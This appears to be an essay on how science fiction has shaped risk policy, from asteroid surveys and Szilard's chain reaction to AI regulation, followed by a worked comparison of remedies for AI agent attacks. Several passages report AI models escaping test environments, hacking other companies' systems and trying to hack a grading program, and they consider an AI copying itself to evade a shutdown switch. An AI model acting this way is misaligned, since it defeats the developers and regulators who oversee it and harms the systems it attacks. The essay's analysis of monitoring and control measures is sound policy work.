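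A rough calculation shows why the search was attractive. Suppose that an impact kills a billion people once every 300,000 years, or about 3,300 people a year on average. A second NASA committee published a cheaper plan in 1995 that would have cost about $60 million over 15 years, or $4 million a year. If early warning helped prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the search would cost about $12,000 for each life saved. That excludes the cost of deflecting an asteroid, which a government would pay only after finding one on course to hit Earth. Even if the true cost per life were ten times higher, the search would still compare well with many other safety measures.

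Little happened for several years. In May 1998, while the comet film *Deep Impact* was in cinemas, Chapman testified to a House subcommittee. In his statement, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (1998), he called an impact as large as the film's "an appropriate topic for science fiction, but nothing to worry about". He asked members to think instead about asteroids roughly a mile wide. He put an American's chance of dying from an impact at 1 in 20,000, about the same as from an airliner crash and higher than from a flood.

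That year NASA agreed with Congress on a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across. In September 2011 NASA announced that it had found 911 of an estimated 981, or 93% (JPL, *NASA Space Telescope Finds Fewer Asteroids Near Earth*, 2011). None of them threatens the Earth in the next few centuries. The announcement came about three years after the 2008 deadline given in a record from the U.S. House of Representatives. A better estimate of the total also helped NASA meet the goal, since 911 would have been only 46% of the 2,000 asteroids that astronomers had expected.

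Films may have helped Spaceguard get attention. Chapman wrote in October 1998 that two blockbusters released that summer were "beginning to force more serious consideration" of the danger from near-Earth objects. But *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison, 1999) records that a House committee had already asked for a ten-year catalogue of these objects in 1994, so the films did not supply the remedy. The name Spaceguard came from Clarke's novel, but the scientists who asked for money argued from risks and costs.

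The name has not guaranteed success since then. In 2005 Congress set NASA the harder target of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, which NASA missed by a wide margin. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* gives 2028 as the launch date for a new space telescope, which would then need 10 to 12 years to reach the target.

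### Szilard and the atomic bomb

A novel had a more direct influence on the physicist Leo Szilard. In H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), scientists learn to release the energy of atoms in 1933, and countries destroy one another's cities with "atomic bombs" in the 1950s. Szilard read it in 1932 and later recalled that he had regarded it only as fiction.

In September 1933 Szilard thought of a way that what Wells had imagined might come true. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two would produce four, and so on. After 80 doublings the reaction would involve more than 10<sup>24</sup> atoms, about as many as in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He explained afterwards that he knew what the invention would mean because he had read Wells.

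This is better evidence of influence than the stories about presidents and films, because the person who made the decision gave the novel as a reason. But it is a recollection from years later, and Szilard gave experiments more weight than the novel. The elements he tried did not work, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that there was no longer a point in keeping the patent secret. A few weeks later he learned that uranium atoms could split, and he withdrew the letter. In March 1939 he and Walter Zinn found that splitting uranium did give off extra neutrons. That August Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped to write, warning President Roosevelt about the bomb.

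Wells took his physics from a book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, so the novel contained some real science. It also got a good deal wrong, such as bombs that go on exploding for days and that airmen drop by hand. Wells's remedy was a world government. Szilard accepted his warning but first chose secrecy, which did not last because physicists in Paris published similar measurements in the spring of 1939. He then pressed for American research, to avoid leaving the bomb to Germany.

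People remember this case because Wells turned out to be right, and nobody has counted the scientists who wasted years pursuing an idea from a novel.

### Dismissing a danger because it sounds like a film

Asteroid researchers had to overcome ridicule as well as a lack of money. The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) quotes Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's near-Earth object programme, recalling a "giggle factor" when anyone said asteroids could be dangerous. People laughed and asked when the last one had hit. A commentator in Breaking Defense complained that the public took the threat no more seriously than the aliens in *Men in Black*.

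Hilden reports in *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other threats, has found the Terminator an especially persistent nuisance in public discussion.

An article in a Santa Clara University law journal links calls for pauses in AI development, legal moratoria and a federal licensing agency to decades of films and television series in which machines rebel and kill people. It combines this claim about the source of people's fears with objections to the policies, and the two need separate answers.

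On fears, the article draws on social-science research to claim that such stories lead audiences to see AI negatively. The evidence is mixed. Young and Carpenter found that calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition to them, and in the Delaware survey frequent viewers of science fiction were more supportive of developing AI than others were.

If films have made people afraid of AI, and would have done so whether or not AI was dangerous, then the public's fear is evidence of neither danger nor safety. Someone who had concluded from technical arguments that there was a 20% chance of disaster should still think so after learning that films had this effect.

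The article's objections to the policies do not depend on the influence of *The Terminator*. One is that a pause might be hard to lift, because people tend to prefer whatever arrangement they already have. This is a reasonable worry, but legislators could address it by having the pause expire unless they voted to renew it. The same preference can also make it hard to introduce regulation where there is none. The other objection is that licensing might stifle innovation and make companies less competitive. How serious that is depends largely on which companies would need a licence.

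The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued similarly in a July 2022 essay, reprinted in Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022), that relentlessly gloomy fiction prepares the public for rules that treat inventions as "guilty until proven innocent". He thinks such rules would slow progress in medicine and transport and drive talented people out of the field. He names other remedies, including industry standards, lawsuits, product recalls and consumer-protection law.

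But Thierer also ties belief in the fears to one kind of remedy. If there were "a kernel of truth" in them, he writes, people should adopt some of the extreme measures that Nick Bostrom has suggested, such as worldwide surveillance of researchers. This gives a reader who finds surveillance intolerable a motive to reject the fears as well. Campbell and Kay found the same effect with climate policy. Someone can think AI is very dangerous and still support only outside testing.

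### What happened in 2026

Thierer's factual claims have aged badly. He wrote that the vast majority of experts saw no possibility of machines with human-equivalent knowledge "any time soon", and quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that fears of runaway AI "aren't even remotely well grounded". But Shane Legg now thinks a basic form of human-level AI will probably arrive before 2028.

One of the most familiar scenarios in science fiction has also happened in reality. Finn notes that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google escaped from secure test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. Anyone who had dismissed this possibility because it sounded like a film would have been wrong.

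The incidents do not match the films very closely, though. The attempt by OpenAI's agents to hack their grading program looks more like cheating than rebellion. It is closer to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that a capable machine could do great damage while pursuing a fixed objective, without any wish for power.

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) criticises both Russell's argument and Bostrom's. Some of his objections need an answer. He points out that Bostrom assumes superintelligence is possible without explaining how it would arise, and that researchers who study human extinction neglect well-documented harms. But he also objects that Bostrom's work is "replete with science-fictional tropes", a complaint that does not help anyone judge whether Bostrom is right. The escapes make it harder to dismiss the loss of control as speculation, but they do not answer Grba's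 complaint about neglected harms.

They also don't show that a pause or a licensing agency is the right response. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). That exemption could decide whether European regulators can act at all, yet it is a legal detail that films are unlikely to cover.

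### Stories about the traffic jam

Science fiction may be more useful for thinking through a technology's side effects than for choosing a remedy. Hudson, Finn and Wylie looked for better material for policymakers than the killer robot. They analysed almost 100 recent works of science fiction about AI, interviewed technologists and writers, and commissioned new stories with replies from experts.

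The existing stories were not much help with liability law, which has to settle how much a system can decide for itself, where it begins and ends, and who owns or controls it. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, Finn recalls that the stories left all of these points ambiguous.

Finn, who founded the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, still thinks that writers can do better. He argues that good science fiction writers imagine the traffic jam as well as the car, an idea he credits to Asimov and Frederik Pohl. Unlike a patent applicant, a novelist who puts an invention into a scene has to decide who pays for it, who maintains it and what happens when it goes wrong in everyday use.

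Past futurists were worse at predicting social effects than technology, which is a reason for caution. Finn accepts that stories predict badly, noting that *Star Trek* had something like the mobile phone but mostly left out spam and disinformation. He wants stories to give people possibilities to discuss, and advises people to imagine two or three futures instead of one. A wrong prediction then does less harm, because a committee that has considered three side effects is not relying on any one of them.

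His best evidence is a reply to the first story in his centre's series. In the story, by Paolo Bacigalupi, a robot companion kills her owner and a detective has to decide whether the death was murder or the result of a faulty product. Ryan Calo, a specialist in robotics law, wrote that the story had revealed a connection "that had never before occurred to me". This is more persuasive than general praise for imagination because it describes a specific benefit to an expert.

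Finn also describes a workshop where experts on nuclear policy found it almost impossible to imagine a world without nuclear weapons. After several years of work with writers and futurists, the organisation that held the workshop rebuilt itself around a broader project on global risks. Finn's centre organises such collaborations, so he has a stake in their success, and he doesn't compare them with ordinary meetings of the same experts.

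Stories can also influence AI itself. Finn points out that language models learn from fiction about AI, and that Anthropic has trained some models on stories in which AI assistants give sound advice in ethically difficult situations. Developers can test this use of fiction by comparing the behavior of models trained with and without the stories, which is much easier than testing fiction's effect on a parliament.

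### Cautionary tales as instruction manuals

The historian Jill Lepore thinks technology leaders draw the wrong lessons from the fiction they admire. In her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), she accuses them of "reading cautionary tales as instruction manuals" (quoted in Business Standard, 2026). In Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*, she says, for example, that many of them missed the warnings in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and took it as a fantasy in which machines decide how people live.

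Lepore also thinks they read too narrowly. In an interview for Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she says they prefer Heinlein and Asimov to Octavia Butler, Ursula Le Guin and Ted Chiang. She praises Chiang's interpretation of Bostrom's thought experiment in which a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible eventually kills everyone. Chiang observed that modern corporations already pursue a single goal without pity or remorse. The same story might therefore persuade Bostrom's readers that governments should restrain AI, and Chiang's readers that governments should restrain companies.

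Lepore infers how these people read science fiction from what they say and build, which is weak evidence. For instance, Sam Altman referred to the film *Her* when OpenAI introduced a talking version of ChatGPT, but he may simply have liked the voice. Even a correct reading would not settle policy, because novelists invent their warnings as well as their utopias. Lepore also relies on fiction when she says that "what always happens in the stories" is that the machine reaches natural limits and stops. She connects this with the opposition to data centres in American elections. The votes are evidence that people want to slow construction, but the stories give no reason to expect that they will succeed.

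Thierer and Lepore both believe that science fiction has influenced AI policy. Thierer fears that it will lead to too much regulation, while Lepore thinks that misreading science fiction has helped companies escape democratic control. Either could be right about the influence and still be wrong about what governments should do.

### What the good cases have in common

Clarke wrote about asteroid impacts and Wells about atomic bombs, but scientists could check both dangers independently of the fiction, by counting craters and measuring neutrons.

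NASA's committee and Szilard also felt free to change the remedies in the stories they drew on. The committee kept the name from Clarke's story but compared radar with telescopes, and Szilard ignored Wells's world government. Military planners who insisted on putting crews in spacecraft were less flexible, partly because, as Slaughter found, the stories they knew left out control from the ground.

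The first steps were cheap and easy to reverse. A secret patent cost Szilard little, and he could drop the secrecy when his experiments failed. An asteroid survey is useful even if it finds nothing on a collision course, because people can then stop worrying about the asteroids it has tracked. A story can be a good enough reason to spend a little money on finding out whether a danger is real. A costly remedy that is hard to undo, as a worldwide halt to AI might be, needs much stronger support.

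AI only partly resembles the cases where science fiction was a good guide. Astronomers could estimate the rate of asteroid impacts from craters, but there is no comparable record of AI takeovers, so people have to argue about the odds. But people can count how often AI systems escape from test environments. A government could require companies to report and explain each escape, much as Amodei proposes for serious incidents. That would cost little, and the reports would help engineers build better test environments even if the worst fears about AI proved wrong.

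## What makes people compare a proposal with its alternatives?

A committee might read about a worldwide halt to AI one month and about incident reports the next, and judge each idea by itself. If it reads about both on the same day, it may reach a different conclusion. Psychologists call these two ways of judging separate evaluation and joint evaluation. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein review many studies in which people's preferences changed between the two.

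### Two dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary, with between $10 and $50 to spend. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both, while the rest saw only one and read that the shop had no other music dictionary. The table gives the average price they said they would pay.

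| | A: 10,000 entries, like new | B: 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |

The $4 difference between the groups who saw only one dictionary is weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. But the reversal as a whole was much too large for chance to explain.

Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who saw only one dictionary therefore judged it by the condition of its cover, while those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries as the other.

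If this is right, telling people what is normal should have the same effect as showing them an alternative. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One had clearer sound (0.003% distortion against 0.01%), and the other held more discs (20 against 5). Students who saw only one player offered more for the one that held 20 discs, while those who saw both tended to offer more for the clearer one. Hsee told other students that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. These students offered more for the clearer player even when they saw only one.

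A familiar image could help a proposal when people judge it on its own, as an intact cover did. Most people know at once what a "kill switch" is and whether they like the sound of it, but few could say whether preventing a sixth of the damage from AI accidents for $100 million a year is a good result. This is an inference, because Hsee's students judged consumer goods and job candidates, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with policies that differ in imagery. The image could also hurt a proposal, as the "giggle factor" hurt asteroid research.

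Hsee advises sellers to have their product judged alone if it is better on the features that are easy to judge. An advocate whose proposal has a gripping picture but mediocre results has the same reason to avoid mentioning alternatives. The CD player results suggest that a committee with only one proposal can easily guard against this by asking what similar measures usually achieve.

Joint evaluation can mislead people too. Hsee and Zhang (2004) describe someone choosing between an interesting job at $60,000 and a tedious one at $70,000. Side by side, the extra $10,000 looks important, but the person will live with only one salary and may hardly notice the difference. Hsee and Zhang call this tendency to overestimate the effect of a difference the distinction bias. The bias is less of a problem when the options differ in deaths or financial losses, which are just as real if nobody compares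 them.

### How often managers consider only one option

Outside the laboratory, people making important decisions often consider only one option. The management scholar Paul Nutt spent two decades collecting decisions by senior managers in the United States and Canada. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) analyses 356 of them, about a quarter from public agencies. For each decision, Nutt interviewed the person responsible and another participant separately, then revised a written account until both agreed on what had happened.

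Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organisation put it into practice and kept it in use for two years. By this measure about half failed. Managers developed more than one option in fewer than 20% of the decisions. The success rate was 56% when they had only one option and 70% when they had several.

In one of the failures, an air-conditioning manufacturer took up another company's design for a solar heat pump during an energy crisis. It spent eight years trying to make an essential part, a heat wheel, but never found a suitable material. Its chief executive did not look for a design without the wheel or for another way to heat and cool homes efficiently. He gave up only after energy prices fell.

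These results are correlations. Managers with more time, money or support may have found it easier both to develop several options and to carry out the one they chose. The sample is also fairly small. If about 70 decisions had several options, the gap of 14 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, and that calculation assumes a random sample, which this was not.

Nutt's measure also records whether a decision lasted, not whether it did any good. The Strategic Defense Initiative would have counted as a success because the government kept it going for ten years. Nutt did find that participants rated decisions more highly when they stayed in use, but people may overrate projects they helped carry out. His earlier study of 168 decisions, *The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making*, included merit among its measures of success. The few managers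 who combined practices from several sources did best.

*How Do You Search for the Best Alternative?* reports an experiment in which generating more solutions did not consistently improve people's results. A wider variety of solutions helped, but only with complex problems. AI policy is complex, so a committee would probably learn more from three different remedies than from ten versions of a licensing scheme.

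### What official rules require

Some governments require officials to compare options. The European Commission, for example, prepares an impact assessment for major laws. *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments* (Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers for the European Parliament, describes the main requirements. Officials must start from a baseline, meaning what would happen if nothing changed, and set out a wide range of options. They then compare these on the same criteria, including effectiveness and cost. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) adds that they should quantify significant effects where possible.

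American agencies follow similar rules for major regulations, under a 1993 executive order and a 2003 guidance document called Circular A-4. They describe what would happen without the regulation, estimate benefits and costs in money where they can, and generally analyse at least three options, including one stricter than the agency's choice and one less strict. The government replaced the circular in 2023, but in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to bring back the 2003 version.

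An agency could consider three options that differ only in strictness. For example, it could compare giving data centres ten minutes, an hour or a day to shut down their AI systems, without asking whether something other than a shutdown would work better. The circular asks agencies to consider other kinds of remedy, such as fees or publishing information, but an agency could meet the minimum of three options without doing so.

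Officials can also meet the requirement by adding options that nobody would choose. On Hsee's account, a bookseller could make Dictionary A look impressive by putting it beside one with 5,000 entries. The European Commission's rules forbid such padding, and its *General principles of better regulation* (2023) states that "evidence should inform political decisions – not the other way around".

Anglmayer and colleagues' study gives some idea of how often officials break this rule. It covers 143 of the 203 assessments the Commission published between December 2019 and November 2024.

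| Finding | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| At least three options besides the baseline | 79% |
| Two options | 19% |
| One option | 2% |
| Realistic alternatives | 66% |
| Only partly realistic alternatives | 28% |
| Unrealistic alternatives | 6% |

About a third of the assessments did not offer fully realistic alternatives, down from about half in the previous review. In some cases officials had put the same measures in several of the options, so those measures were bound to do well.

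These figures don't show how often officials padded the list on purpose. An unrealistic option may result from haste or from legal limits on what the EU can do. But in its 2023 report, the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board complained that some options were designed to support a preferred one. It found that the section on options was the weakest part of the first drafts it reviewed that year.

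Checking proposals earlier could help, since officials have less reason to invent alternatives before they have chosen a favourite. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee reports that a new framework has moved its scrutiny to an earlier stage and focused it on the reasons for acting and the choice of options (RPC, 2025). Only 27 of the 77 submissions it received in 2024–25 came under the new framework, so it is too early to know whether the options have improved.

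Many of the proposals that get the most attention never go through such a process. Authors, campaigners, and members of the US Congress who introduce bills don't have to write impact assessments. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots was a request to the Commission, which would have had to assess electronic personhood only if it had proposed a major law on it.

### A shutdown law for data centres

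Anyone can make a rough comparison without waiting for officials. Several AI proposals include some kind of off switch, from the opt-out mechanisms in the 2017 resolution to the global switch that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants. A modest version would be a law requiring large data centres to be able to shut down their AI systems. The figures in the example below are invented.

In plain words, the "kill switch" proposal would require the owner of a large data centre to be able to stop all AI work there within an hour of an official order, and to practise doing so twice a year. Stating it this way raises questions that are easy to miss in the phrase "kill switch", such as who can give the order and whether hospital records in the same building would stay available.

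**Separating the diagnosis from the remedy** The diagnosis is that AI agents sometimes attack other computer systems, as OpenAI's did in 2026, and that the damage grows because people are slow to stop them. Someone could accept that the attacks happen but think most of the delay comes from failing to notice them, and a switch would not help people notice them sooner.

**List three other remedies.** The government could require:

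- monitoring, in which independent software watches what agents do and alerts staff
- isolation, in which developers test agents only on computers with no connection to the internet
- reporting, in which developers tell a regulator about each attack so that others can avoid the same mistake

**People can compare proposals by estimating each one on the same measures, here damage prevented and cost.** It helps to choose the measures before looking at the options. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite many experiments in which people judging alternatives focused on whatever was most prominent and neglected other relevant information.

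Suppose attacks cause $1.2 billion of damage a year. They last 24 hours on average, and damage builds up at a steady rate, so each hour accounts for $50 million of the yearly total. People take 19 hours to notice an attack and another 5 to find someone with authority and shut the system down.

The shutdown law would cut those 5 hours to 1, preventing $200 million of damage. Equipment and drills cost $60 million a year, and a $400 million mistaken shutdown once every ten years would add an average of $40 million a year. Monitoring would cut the time to notice an attack from 19 hours to 7. Isolation would prevent a quarter of the attacks, and reporting would prevent 5%.

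| Remedy | Damage prevented ($ million a year) | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shutdown law | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Monitoring | 600 | 150 | 450 |
| Isolation | 300 | 80 | 220 |
| Reporting | 60 | 10 | 50 |

The shutdown law is better than doing nothing but ranks third among the four remedies, which is a reason to start with monitoring but not to reject the law. Monitoring and the shutdown law save different hours, so a government that could afford both would gain $550 million a year.

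**It helps to state what finding would change the ranking.** The ranking here depends heavily on how the 24 hours divide between noticing an attack and stopping it. If monitoring always cuts the time to notice by the same proportion, the shutdown law ranks higher when stopping the attack takes more than about 9 of those hours. Investigators could learn the actual split from the timelines of past incidents.

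The ranking could also change if the government counted much rarer disasters. Some people want a switch mainly to stop an AI that nobody could stop otherwise. Suppose a disaster costing $1 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, for an average cost of $1 billion a year. If the switch would prevent half of these disasters and the other remedies none, its net gain would rise to $600 million and it would rank first. But if such an AI would already have copied itself to other data centres, the switch would prevent few of these disasters. Supporters and critics would therefore need to investigate whether a shutdown works against a system that tries to avoid it, which drills with ordinary software cannot establish.

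### The cost of comparing

Comparing proposals takes time, and a danger may grow in the meantime. Anglmayer and colleagues found that in 2024 an average of 154 days passed between the scrutiny board's final opinion and the publication of an assessment. AI can change a great deal in five months. Nutt argues that time pressure is often artificial, and that managers who seized on a ready-made solution lost the time they had saved because they had to keep fixing it. But his evidence comes mostly from hospitals and companies, and he was not studying emergencies.

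The EU is now having this argument about its own rules. EPICENTER, a network of think tanks, warns in *Speed Over Substance* (2026) that the Commission's planned reform of lawmaking may put speed before quality and weaken impact assessments. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU, backed simpler rules in September but called for stronger evidence and clearer safeguards, according to its *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026).

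A government can reduce the delay by matching the effort it puts into comparing alternatives to the decision. A one-page table may be enough for a reporting rule that the government could repeal next year. In an emergency, it could adopt a remedy at once and have it expire on a set date unless a proper comparison supports it.

Comparisons also tend to give more weight to whatever is easy to measure. The assessments that Anglmayer and colleagues studied quantified costs in 42% of cases but benefits in only 26%. A reader who sees a precise cost beside a vague benefit may conclude that doing nothing is best. This is a particular problem for AI safety, where the main benefit may be avoiding a disaster that has never happened.

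Leaving out numbers that are hard to estimate can distort the ranking more than guessing them. In the shutdown example, reporting comes last because the table counts only the attacks that reporting prevents directly. But the reports would also reveal how long people take to stop an attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the reports would show it takes 13 of the 24 hours. The shutdown law would then be worth $500 million a year and monitoring only about $197 million, so a government that had chosen monitoring could gain about $303 million a year by switching. A 10% chance of learning this is worth about $30 million a year, which raises reporting's net gain from $50 million to $80 million.
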